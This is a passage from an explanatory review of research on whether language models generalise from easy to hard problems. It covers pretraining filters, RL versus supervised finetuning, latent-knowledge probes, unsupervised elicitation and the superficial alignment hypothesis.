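Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion weights. At the smallest size, LittleLearner did better than the control on elementary problems. They suggest this is because a small model has limited capacity, and LittleLearner used none of it for algebra or calculus. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes. Going from 0.6 to 5 billion weights improved LittleLearner a lot on elementary problems and somewhat on sixth- and seventh-grade ones. On eighth-grade problems, its score stayed near zero at all three sizes, while the gap between it and the control widened as the models grew.

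The partial gains in grades 6 and 7 may reflect the grade labels more than the model's abilities. Li and colleagues excluded one sixth-grade standard, on equations of the form x + p = q, because its problems were really third-grade subtraction, such as finding how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414. Some of the standards they kept have the same weakness. A sixth-grade standard on decimals, for example, requires pupils to do familiar arithmetic *fluently*, which a written answer can't show. A model could therefore improve on "sixth-grade" problems without learning anything new.

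Notation also makes the eighth-grade floor hard to interpret. The fourth stage of filtering removed the pages it detected as containing exponents, roots or algebraic equations, so LittleLearner may fail questions that use those symbols because it can't interpret them, even if it could do the reasoning. Li and colleagues showed that the harder problems have about the same readability scores as the elementary ones, but those scores are based on the length of words and sentences, not on whether the symbols are familiar. There is some evidence that presentation matters, since LittleLearner did worse on bare arithmetic than on word problems with seventh-grade decimals, while the control did about equally well on both.

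Li and colleagues also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem, in case LittleLearner had some eighth-grade ability that rarely showed. LittleLearner still solved fewer eighth-grade problems than the control, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its total is fewer than half of the control's in the main text and about two-thirds in the appendix.

Both figures are surprisingly high for a model that scores near zero on a single attempt, and luck could explain part of them. An answer that a model produces once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 attempts. Li and colleagues removed standards with fewer than 30 distinct answers and questions that contain their own answer, but they checked only the final number, not the working.

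Both models' scores rose little after about 100 attempts. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that LittleLearner had reached the limit of its ability. The harder problems that LittleLearner never solved provide more convincing evidence. The control got these right in 5.1% of attempts, about four times its rate on the elementary problems that LittleLearner never solved. So the control has at least some ability that LittleLearner doesn't show even with more sampling.

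### Training LittleLearner further

Li and colleagues next tested whether later training could make up for the missing text. They applied SFT on 108,000 mathematics problems with written solutions and 526,000 reading-comprehension items, then GRPO on mathematics problems. LittleLearner's SFT data were all elementary-level, while the control's came from the same sources without the grade filter.

| Pretraining | SFT data | GRPO problems | Elementary score | Score above grade 5 |
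|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Elementary | Elementary | Clear gain | Small gain |
| Filtered | Elementary | All grades | Clear gain | Same small gain |
| Unfiltered | All grades | All grades | Slightly larger gain | Much larger gain |
| Unfiltered | Elementary | Elementary | Not reported | Not reported |

Adding harder problems to LittleLearner's GRPO data made no difference, but GRPO may hardly have used them, so the result isn't strong evidence that the model couldn't learn from them. Every 150 to 300 steps, Li and colleagues narrowed the training pool to problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. A problem with a 0.1% success rate has less than a 2% chance of passing that check. Leaving such problems in wouldn't have helped, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

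LittleLearner also had no supervised training on the harder material. It could have learned from written solutions to eighth-grade problems even if it couldn't solve any itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RL can't easily supply concepts missing from pretraining, but it doesn't show that finetuning in general can't.

Worked examples in the prompt didn't help with the harder problems either. Li and colleagues wrote three solutions by hand for each of 43 elementary standards and tried them in different styles, with these results for the 5-billion-weight LittleLearner after SFT:

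| Examples in the prompt | Elementary problems | Problems above grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Final answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

LittleLearner copied the style of the examples closely. When the examples contained only final answers, its average output shrank from 352 characters to 41, and without any working it got most problems wrong. Even the best examples added only 2.8 points on elementary problems. We can therefore conclude little from their adding nothing on harder problems, because this model gains little from examples even when it has the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size than in leading models.

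Explaining the method in the prompt didn't work any better. It changed neither LittleLearner's answers nor its accuracy. For one sixth-grade standard, the prompt explained the long division of 3,432 by 12 step by step, in language suitable for a fifth-grader.

### The missing comparison

The last row of the training table gives the most useful condition for this topic. If pretraining is what lets a model generalise from easy finetuning data to hard problems, the control should improve on eighth-grade problems after finetuning on elementary ones, and LittleLearner should not. Li and colleagues report no such run in the main text or the appendix. Their control had harder material in both pretraining and finetuning, so its larger gain above fifth grade could have come from either.

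If the control gained 10 points on eighth-grade problems after elementary training alone, while LittleLearner gained 1, that would be direct evidence that pretraining makes the difference. If the control also gained only 1 point, its larger gain in the published experiment would probably have come from the harder finetuning data. Li and colleagues offer both base models for download on their project page, so another group could run this test.

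The other big limit is the model's small size. According to the LittleLearner model card, the chat version solves only 31.4% of *elementary* problems on a single attempt, though it solves 78.7% within 64 attempts. A model that has barely learned its own curriculum is unlikely to go beyond it. A larger model that had mastered fifth-grade mathematics might do better on the grades above.

The size of the gap also depends on technical choices such as tokenisation. In a test with 2-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues changed the tokeniser to split every number into single digits. On problems above fifth grade, this raised the control's score from 4.6% to 10.3%, but LittleLearner's only from 1.1% to 1.8%. The gap more than doubled even though the level of the text stayed the same.

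### Problems with a known number of steps

Filtering a corpus can limit the concepts a model sees, but nobody can count the reasoning steps in billions of tokens of web text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by generating all their training data. Their models have only 100 million weights and are pretrained on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, half of them with 8 to 10.

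A program generates a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. One problem gives facts about the schools in three towns and asks how many public high schools one of the towns has. The program can check every step of the model's solution against the graph. An answer counts as correct only if all the required steps and the final number are right, which mostly prevents lucky guesses from counting.

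The base model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations at pass@128. RL made it more reliable on a single attempt. It left pass@128 unchanged whatever the difficulty of the RL problems, but that score had almost no room to improve.

On longer problems, the difficulty of the RL data mattered a great deal. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points across the 11 to 14 and 15 to 20 ranges. Reward stopped rising when the RL problems had 7 to 10 operations, because the model already solved them, and when they had 17 to 20, because it almost never did. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the range in between the *edge of competence*. They advise developers to pick problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves at least once in many, and to repeat the selection as the model improves.

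The gains on the 15–20 range matter most for easy-to-hard generalisation, because those problems are longer than any in either stage of training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also measured how much probability the models assigned to correct solutions, which can show progress before a model gets whole problems right. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, training on easier problems with 11 to 14 operations helped more than training on problems with 17 to 20, which matched the difficulty of the test.

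The improvement in probability shrank smoothly as the test problems got further from the training range. Kordi and colleagues found a similar pattern with finetuning, but their models' pretraining data and the exact gaps between their difficulty bins were unknown. Here, difficulty is measured in a fixed unit, the arithmetic operation.

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue kept RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations and changed the share of longer problems in pretraining. The pretraining data always totalled 10 billion tokens, which makes this a cleaner test of pretraining than SmolLM provides. Models did better both before and after RL as the share of longer problems rose. RL helped most when these problems made up about a fifth of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It helped little when the pretraining data contained almost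 none of them.

### How much exposure is enough?

Harder problems can also involve unfamiliar subjects. To study this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models mostly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems, all with only two operations, made up 0% to 10% of the corpus. They then ran RL on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length.

RL failed to make the models good at school problems when the pretraining data contained none, or when such problems made up only 0.1% of the data (about 10 million tokens). When they made up 1% (about 100 million tokens), the models learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. Pretraining had included long zoo problems and very short school problems, and RL enabled the models to combine what they had learned from each.

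GRPO's need for an occasional success probably explains the threshold, so supervised training might have worked even at 0%.

The 1% figure itself shouldn't be applied to ordinary models. These small models were trained only on the generated problems, so at 0% a phrase such as "elementary school" is new to them. A web-trained model has processed plenty of text about schools, even if none of it was an arithmetic problem.

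In a separate experiment, 0.1% of the pretraining data were school problems of all lengths, rather than only two-operation problems. RL on zoo problems alone then substantially improved performance on school problems. A little exposure to complete, long solutions seems more useful than the same amount of exposure to single steps, although the two experiments also differed in their RL data.

When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, RL on zoo problems alone transferred very little to school problems. Making a tenth of the RL problems school problems raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points. So even a model that had learned the basics in pretraining needed some RL training in the new setting.

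These thresholds are similar to the 0.09% of LittleLearner's passages that mention later school topics, but mostly by coincidence. A model learns much less mathematics from a passing mention of the Pythagorean theorem than from a worked problem, and the percentages apply to corpora of very different sizes.

### Supervised training just above the limit

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared RL with further supervised training on correct solutions, again mostly for problems with 11 to 14 operations. They call the supervised stage mid-training because it comes between pretraining and RL. They tried different splits of a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL.

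On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, supervised training did better than RL alone, and the best single-attempt scores came from spending 80% of the computation on supervised training and 20% on RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the opposite split scored best. So the models learned to solve problems of a given length from solutions of that length, but RL was better at extending this ability to longer problems. Mordig and colleagues likewise found that GRPO generalised to longer problems better than SFT on written solutions.

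Some supervised training still helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue report that combining it with RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. With larger budgets, though, RL alone had the best pass@128 in this range.

These results suggest a way to improve LittleLearner's training. The model rarely solved the harder problems, so RL had few correct solutions to reinforce. Supervised lessons for sixth and seventh grade could come first, with RL starting only when the model sometimes solves eighth-grade problems.

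### No successes in 1,024 attempts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also generated all their pretraining data. Their model works with strings of letters and rules such as "replace dff with b". They pretrain it on long sequences of single replacements, some of which shorten the string and some lengthen it. In the later task, the model must reduce a long string to one target letter.

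The difficulty levels are based on a limit of 256 tokens per answer. A solution that makes one replacement at a time just fits at level 1, is one step too long at level 2, and is two steps too long at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are harder still. RL used only problems from levels 1 to 3.

Before RL, the model solved none of the 16 test problems at level 4 or the 16 at level 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve problems from both levels within 16 attempts. It did this by learning to combine replacements into single steps that pretraining had never included. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a".

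This is a larger change than in the arithmetic experiments, where the base model solved some problems just above its range. But the base model scored zero here partly because of the token limit, and it might have solved some of these problems with enough room to write out every replacement. RL taught it a shorter way to do something it could perhaps already do, which is different from teaching it a new rule.

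Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining sequences favoured replacements that shorten the string. They found that the shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had organised single steps into sequences that work towards a reduction; learning the individual rules was not enough. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, two-operation problems in a new setting were enough, but those models had already learned long solutions in another setting.

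### A model with no text after 1930

A cutoff date can exclude a whole field from a model's pretraining data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, all written before digital computers existed. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation.

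Researchers tested whether talkie-style models could learn to program by putting a few random Python functions in the prompt and asking for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. They compared pairs of models of increasing size, one trained on old text and the other on modern text. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but improved slowly as they grew. All of the old-text models' correct programs were either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

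Levine and colleagues suggest that the model may have understood that decoding reverses encoding, but this result is weak evidence for that. The model had 100 attempts and the prompt contained an almost complete answer, so changing one character was closer to editing a program than to writing one.

Some text from after the cutoff also got into talkie's corpus through modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated documents, so the model can give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues describe models with such a cutoff as "contamination-free by construction", which is true in principle but not quite true of talkie. They don't report finding any computer code in the corpus, and the weak programming results suggest that there was little or none.

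Talkie's training text is also lower in quality than its twin's. Most of it comes from scanned pages, and in a separate test, training on uncorrected scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. On general knowledge tests, removing questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 closed only about half the gap between the two models. So the missing subjects can't explain every difference, although they are surely the main reason for the gap in programming.

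Finetuning on a large scale gives a very different result. The developer ricdomolm finetuned talkie on 100,000 recorded attempts at fixing software, and the resulting model, *talkie-1930-coder*, fixed 4.48% of 446 real software problems, or about 20 per run. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the modern twin fixed 5.75%, or about 26 per run, after finetuning on the same kind of data. Web pretraining, which includes plenty of code, added only about six fixes per run.

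Both scores are so low that they had little room to differ. It's still remarkable that a model with essentially no computing in its pretraining data could fix any of these problems. The finetuning data consisted of the same kind of task as the test, so this was not easy-to-hard generalisation. But it does show that enough supervised finetuning can teach a model to do things that pretraining didn't cover, so LittleLearner's results shouldn't be read as a limit on all later training.

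### Longer problems and missing concepts

With RL, only the arithmetic models improved much beyond their pretraining range, and LittleLearner did not, mostly because their tests were harder in different ways. A zoo problem with 18 operations uses the same addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as one with 8, whereas an eighth-grade problem may use exponents or negative numbers, which were almost absent from LittleLearner's corpus. RL also failed for the arithmetic models when they were tested on a subject missing from pretraining.

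The models also differed in how well they had learned the material within their range. The arithmetic model solved nearly all of its pretraining-level problems within 128 attempts, while LittleLearner's chat version still failed a fifth of elementary problems after 64. Part of LittleLearner's failure could therefore come from a weak grasp of fifth-grade mathematics rather than from missing concepts. Telling the two apart would require a larger model trained on far more elementary text, but the strict filter leaves little such text.

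With generated data, researchers could easily run the missing comparison for longer problems. They could pretrain one small model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and another on problems with 2 to 20, using the same number of tokens for each. They could then finetune both on correct solutions to problems with 2 to 5 operations and test them on problems with 15 to 20. If easy finetuning helped only the model pretrained on the longer problems, generalisation would depend on having such problems in the pretraining data. If it helped both, pretraining on the shorter ones would be enough. Finetuning further copies of each model on problems with 15 to 20 operations would give the hard-trained score needed to calculate an SGR.

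## Is the harder ability already in the pretrained model?

Hase and colleagues explain their results by elicitation. On this view, finetuning draws out knowledge and skills the model already has from pretraining, and does so about equally well whether the examples are easy or hard. The alternative is acquisition, in which finetuning teaches the model something new.

The case for elicitation starts with the pretraining corpus, which ranges from third-grade worksheets to physics papers. To predict all of it well, a model needs knowledge at every level. But a base model produces likely text, which isn't always correct. On the web, a physics question might come before a student's mistake, a joke or another question. Finetuning makes one behaviour, "answer correctly", more likely than the others. If that behaviour is the same for third-grade and college questions, examples of either kind can elicit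 it.

The last step is the most doubtful. Ten correct answers to third-grade questions fit both "answer correctly" and "answer like a third-grade textbook". A model that picked up the textbook behaviour might do worse on college physics than it did zero-shot, however much physics it had learned in pretraining. Easy-to-hard generalisation therefore requires both stored knowledge and examples that bring out the right behaviour.

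If finetuning only elicits abilities the pretrained model already has, a few examples should be enough, and easy examples should work about as well as hard ones. Finetuning also shouldn't help with problems that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts.

### Is it only the format?

Another possibility is that the examples only show the model how to lay out an answer. Hase and colleagues tested this with prompts that had the right layout but almost no content. They had ChatGPT write 50 trivial questions in the style of MMLU, such as whether cheese, an apple, a carrot or bread is usually yellow. Another 40 were in the style of StrategyQA, such as whether the sky is green when it's sunny. They put eight or ten of these in a prompt and tested Llama-2-70b and Mixtral on hard questions.

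Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples in the prompt, even among prompts with the right layout, so layout was not all that mattered. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt was significantly better than the others. The clearest case is the earlier StrategyQA result without chain of thought, where easy examples helped Llama-2-70b but hard examples with the same layout barely helped.

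This shows that layout doesn't explain the whole gain, though it could still explain part of it. The result is also some evidence against elicitation, because the trivial questions have correct answers and so demonstrate "answer correctly" just as well as exam questions do. If difficulty made no difference, they should work equally well as training data. Hase and colleagues claim only that elicitation is "largely" independent of difficulty, so their claim allows for some effect. The subject matter could also be responsible, since household objects have little to do with college science.

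### A direction for truth

"Answer correctly" can be a single behaviour only if the model has some internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones across subjects and levels of difficulty. Hase and colleagues suggest that this signal could be the kind of representation Marks and Tegmark described in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023).

As a model processes a statement, each layer produces a long list of activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models simple statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and recorded the activations at the full stop. In the larger models, the true statements formed one cluster and the false ones another. The difference between the cluster averages gives a direction:

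truth direction = average of true statements − average of false statements

A linear probe uses a statement's position along this direction to classify it as true or false. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. This held for the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, and for every probe training method tested.

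A probe like this might just detect likely text, since true statements are often more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the truth probe can't be detecting only likelihood.

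The signal seems to become more general in larger models. In the 7-billion-weight model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-weight model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions. They shared a direction only in the 70-billion-weight model. If easy-to-hard generalisation depended on this signal, we might expect the smallest model to generalise worst. But on MMLU, Llama-2-7b benefited as much from high-school examples as from college ones, so it must have generalised without relying on this signal, unless its score was due to chance.

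To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark also added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it from those of true ones. In the 70-billion-weight model, adding the direction from number comparisons moved the model's verdict on false statements 66% of the way to its usual verdict on true ones. Subtracting it from true statements moved the verdict all the way to the usual one for false statements. In the 13-billion-weight model, the figures were only 26% and 53%, and a direction for likely text did better, at 70% and 54%. Truth and likelihood are very closely correlated for these translations (0.95), so this test can't separate them well.

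Pretraining could plausibly produce such a signal because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that can tell true from false can better predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data with this property. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, then slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones.

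The main limitation for easy-to-hard generalisation is that Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements. On these, a probe for "true" gives the same results as a probe for "commonly believed". Most people may be wrong about harder questions, so a probe for common belief could be nearly perfect on third-grade science and still pick the popular misconception on a college exam.

### Probes trained on easy questions

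In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on harder questions. They finetuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong when it contained the name Bob. For addition problems, for example, the Bob labels marked a sum as true only if its first digit was one too high.

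They then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. To do well, a probe had to keep identifying the correct answers on harder questions while the model itself gave wrong ones.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The best type of probe scored 0.79 on average. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's correct labels scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

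(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, calculated before rounding. They also varied difficulty alone by training and testing on Alice questions, and found that training only on easy examples lowered the scores slightly.

The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 92% |
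| Is a review positive? | 92% |
| Multiplication | 88% |
| Addition | 81% |
| Subtraction | 49% |
| School science (SciQ) | 40% |

SciQ is the closest of these to the science questions Hase and colleagues used, and it has the lowest share in the table. Two other datasets, on capital cities and book authors, gave meaningless ratios because the floor and ceiling were nearly equal, a weakness the SGR also has.

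These results are good evidence that a probe trained on easy questions can identify correct answers to hard ones when the model has them. They are weaker evidence that the answers came from pretraining, because finetuning also gave the models correct labels in the Alice prompts. The datasets are also tidy, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that prompts and probes do worse when the data contain other prominent features that could be mistaken for truth.

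### Finetuning without any labels

If finetuning only draws out what a model already has, it might not need correct labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed an algorithm that has a base model label its own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

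Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from the other labelled items. For each item, the algorithm hides the label, puts all the other labelled items in the prompt and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It then adds up these log probabilities. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Suppose the four claims to be labelled are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Labels that make honesty and correct code the more harmless options are coherent, because each label can be predicted from the others using a single familiar idea of harmlessness. Labels that make honesty and cheating the more harmless options don't contradict each other either, but they score lower because they don't fit any familiar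 idea.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search goes step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. It picks another item, gives it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the current ones, and repairs any contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if the score goes up. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time, so that the search can escape a bad start but eventually settles.
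4. It repeats the last two steps, sometimes returning to items that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues then finetuned Llama 3.1 base models on these labels, using the 8-billion-weight model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-weight model for the other two tasks:

| Task | Zero-shot | ICM labels | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
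| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

They also tried a task that people do poorly, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time with either ICM labels or correct ones.

These results are some of the best evidence for elicitation, because the model improved by 18 to 31 points without any outside answers. Labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but random errors worked much less well, so the advantage of ICM labels must come from how they fit the model's existing concepts. However, all of the tasks involve judging rather than solving. A model may recognise a correct solution that it couldn't have written, so the GSM8K result doesn't show that the base model could already solve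 the problems.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. That poem was always the "better" one, but the instructions were only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing.

The model surely had the ability to detect the word "sun", but it had no indication that this was the standard to apply, and only labels could have provided one. Labels can therefore specify which of many possible standards the model should use, as well as teach a skill or draw one out. For science questions, correctness is the obvious standard, and a few easy examples are enough to indicate it. When the standard is unusual, easy examples will help with hard items only if the same standard is visible in both.

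Results with a larger model are more mixed. Wen and colleagues used ICM to train the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet as a reward model, which scores another model's answers. They then used this reward model to train an assistant by RL. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did worse on mathematics and code. On two difficult sets of reward-model tests, most of their reward models were close to chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet version trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The experiment can't show whether those labels taught the model something or ICM failed to find ability that was already there.

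### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed a broader version of the elicitation idea in *LIMA* (2023). According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and "alignment" (finetuning it into an assistant) only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They finetuned a base model on 1,000 varied prompts, with responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, and it became a capable assistant.

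The hypothesis is about the number of examples, not their difficulty. But if finetuning teaches only style, easy examples should work as well as hard ones in the same style.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that most of the supporting evidence came from people or models comparing chatbot answers, which rewards style. They finetuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a task and measured accuracy instead. It kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

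accuracy = a × D^(1/b)

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. The gains get smaller, but they don't stop after a handful of examples. (The formula can't hold forever, since it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.)

The content of the examples mattered too. Llama 3 8B scored 46.5% on GSM8K after finetuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems, but 14.7% after finetuning on the 1,000 LIMA examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time, which shows that comparisons of style can be misleading.

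Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set. Finetuning therefore improved more than style, which refutes the strict version of the hypothesis.

This doesn't refute elicitation in general, because drawing out an ability may take many examples. A base model might reason soundly on 30% of its attempts and need thousands of examples to do so reliably. Consistent with this, models that started out better at a task stayed better after finetuning. A more direct test would check whether the base model could already solve the newly solved problems, even if only once in 1,000 attempts.

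Their work also includes a clearer case of acquisition. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a two-step question about each. For example, one event was that Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 was by Miley Cyrus, and the question asked for the father of the artist with that year's most streamed song. A version of the model already finetuned on two-step reasoning answered 27% of the questions correctly, and further finetuning on the events raised this to 55%. The new fact came from finetuning, but the event didn't include the name of Cyrus's father, so the model presumably learned that in pretraining.

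### Measuring how much finetuning adds

Part of this disagreement comes from vague terms, since nobody had specified how small a change must be to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a length. They define the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. They write this as C(T at δ), or C(T at δ | model) when the program can use a pretrained model's weights for free. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

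information = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | model)

Suppose the shortest program that solves 70% of GSM8K is 1 gigabyte without a pretrained model and 1 kilobyte with one. Nearly all of the information needed would then be in the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and took the shortest one that reached each score. Some programs put worked examples in a prompt, some finetuned the model on a set of examples, and others added trained weights. A program's length includes its Python script and any examples or weights, but not standard software libraries.

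They compressed the examples using the model itself. Text to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. Examples that the model predicts well therefore take very few bits, and examples it predicts badly take more.

These are some of the results for the Olmo 3 base models from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Model and task | Before | Length of program | After |
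|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | At most 29.6% | 4,358 bits (0.5 KB) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | At most 29.6% | 1.2 million bits (151 KB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 22.6 BLEU | 3,992 bits (0.5 KB) | 34.4 BLEU |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Most of the shortest programs were prompts. The Python script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits (463 bytes) on its own, so if the half-kilobyte programs in the table were also prompts, their examples and instructions added less than 100 bytes after compression.

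The two GSM8K rows show how both sides of the earlier argument can be right. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% with almost no added information, as the hypothesis predicts. The next six points took nearly 300 times as much information, and even much longer programs barely improved on that. The slow improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues found could be this later part of the curve, where further gains require much more information.

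Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran the same methods on a copy of Olmo 3 7B with random weights. With the same finetuning data, its best GSM8K score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, which is strong evidence that pretraining is necessary. But a network with random weights also can't process the language in the questions, so the result doesn't prove that the mathematical ability was already present in the pretrained model.

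SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a long program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. This probably overstates the information required. The GSM8K training set is only about 4 megabytes, so a program that contained the data and repeated the finetuning should score about as well at less than a thousandth of the length.

After their developers had post-trained them (with finetuning and RL), the models performed close to their best with programs of just over a kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, the post-training data included training material for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test they used, so the models may have learned some of these abilities during post-training.

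Low task complexity also doesn't prove that the model already had an ability, because it measures information and ignores computation. A few kilobytes of code could generate arithmetic problems, check the answers and run GRPO for a month. The program would still be short even if the model learned a new skill during that month. The measurements therefore show that a model needs little outside information to do well, which is a weaker claim than that training elicited an existing ability.

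They also did not vary the difficulty of the examples, although this would be a simple extension. Researchers could build one set of programs from easy examples and another from hard ones, and test both on hard problems. If elicitation doesn't depend on the examples' difficulty, programs of the same length from the two sets should get the same score.

### What elicitation leaves unexplained

The biggest problem for the elicitation explanation is Kordi and colleagues' finding that the gain from finetuning fades as test questions get further in difficulty from the training questions. If finetuning simply switched on "answer correctly", it should help at every level of difficulty. Finetuning may well draw out several narrower behaviours instead, such as answering briefly or working through a problem at length, each suited to questions of a certain difficulty. But that would mean difficulty does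 matter, which removes the reason for expecting easy examples to work on hard questions.

Elicitation also doesn't explain why easy examples recovered less of the gain on GSM8K than on science questions. Perhaps knowing a fact is a different kind of ability from carrying out a long calculation. A model can already know a fact and need only a prompt to use it, but it has to get every step of a calculation right, and short examples give no practice in keeping track of many steps.

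The evidence on problems beyond the base model's reach is mixed. LittleLearner fits the elicitation account, since RL on harder problems didn't help a model that had learned almost nothing above fifth-grade level. But Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a letter-replacement model that learned through RL to solve problems far beyond its earlier reach, by combining replacements it knew from pretraining. Calling this elicitation because the model already knew the parts would mean that a model already has almost any skill built from parts it knows.

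## Can training combine easier skills into harder ones?

Under the skill-combination explanation, pretraining gives a model separate skills, and later training teaches it to use them together. A model might be able to convert miles to kilometres and to calculate a percentage, but rarely manage both in one problem. Training on other two-step problems could teach it to carry the result of one step into the next. It could then solve problems that combine skills it had never used together, which would be a new ability even though it learned the individual skills in pretraining.

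Elicitation and skill combination both start from pretrained skills, so the two explanations agree about most problems. They differ over problems that the base model never solves. Elicitation implies that these stay unsolved, but if finetuning teaches a model to combine skills, some should become solvable, as long as the model has the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues in the context of RL that a model that never produces a complete solution may still have all the skills needed for one.

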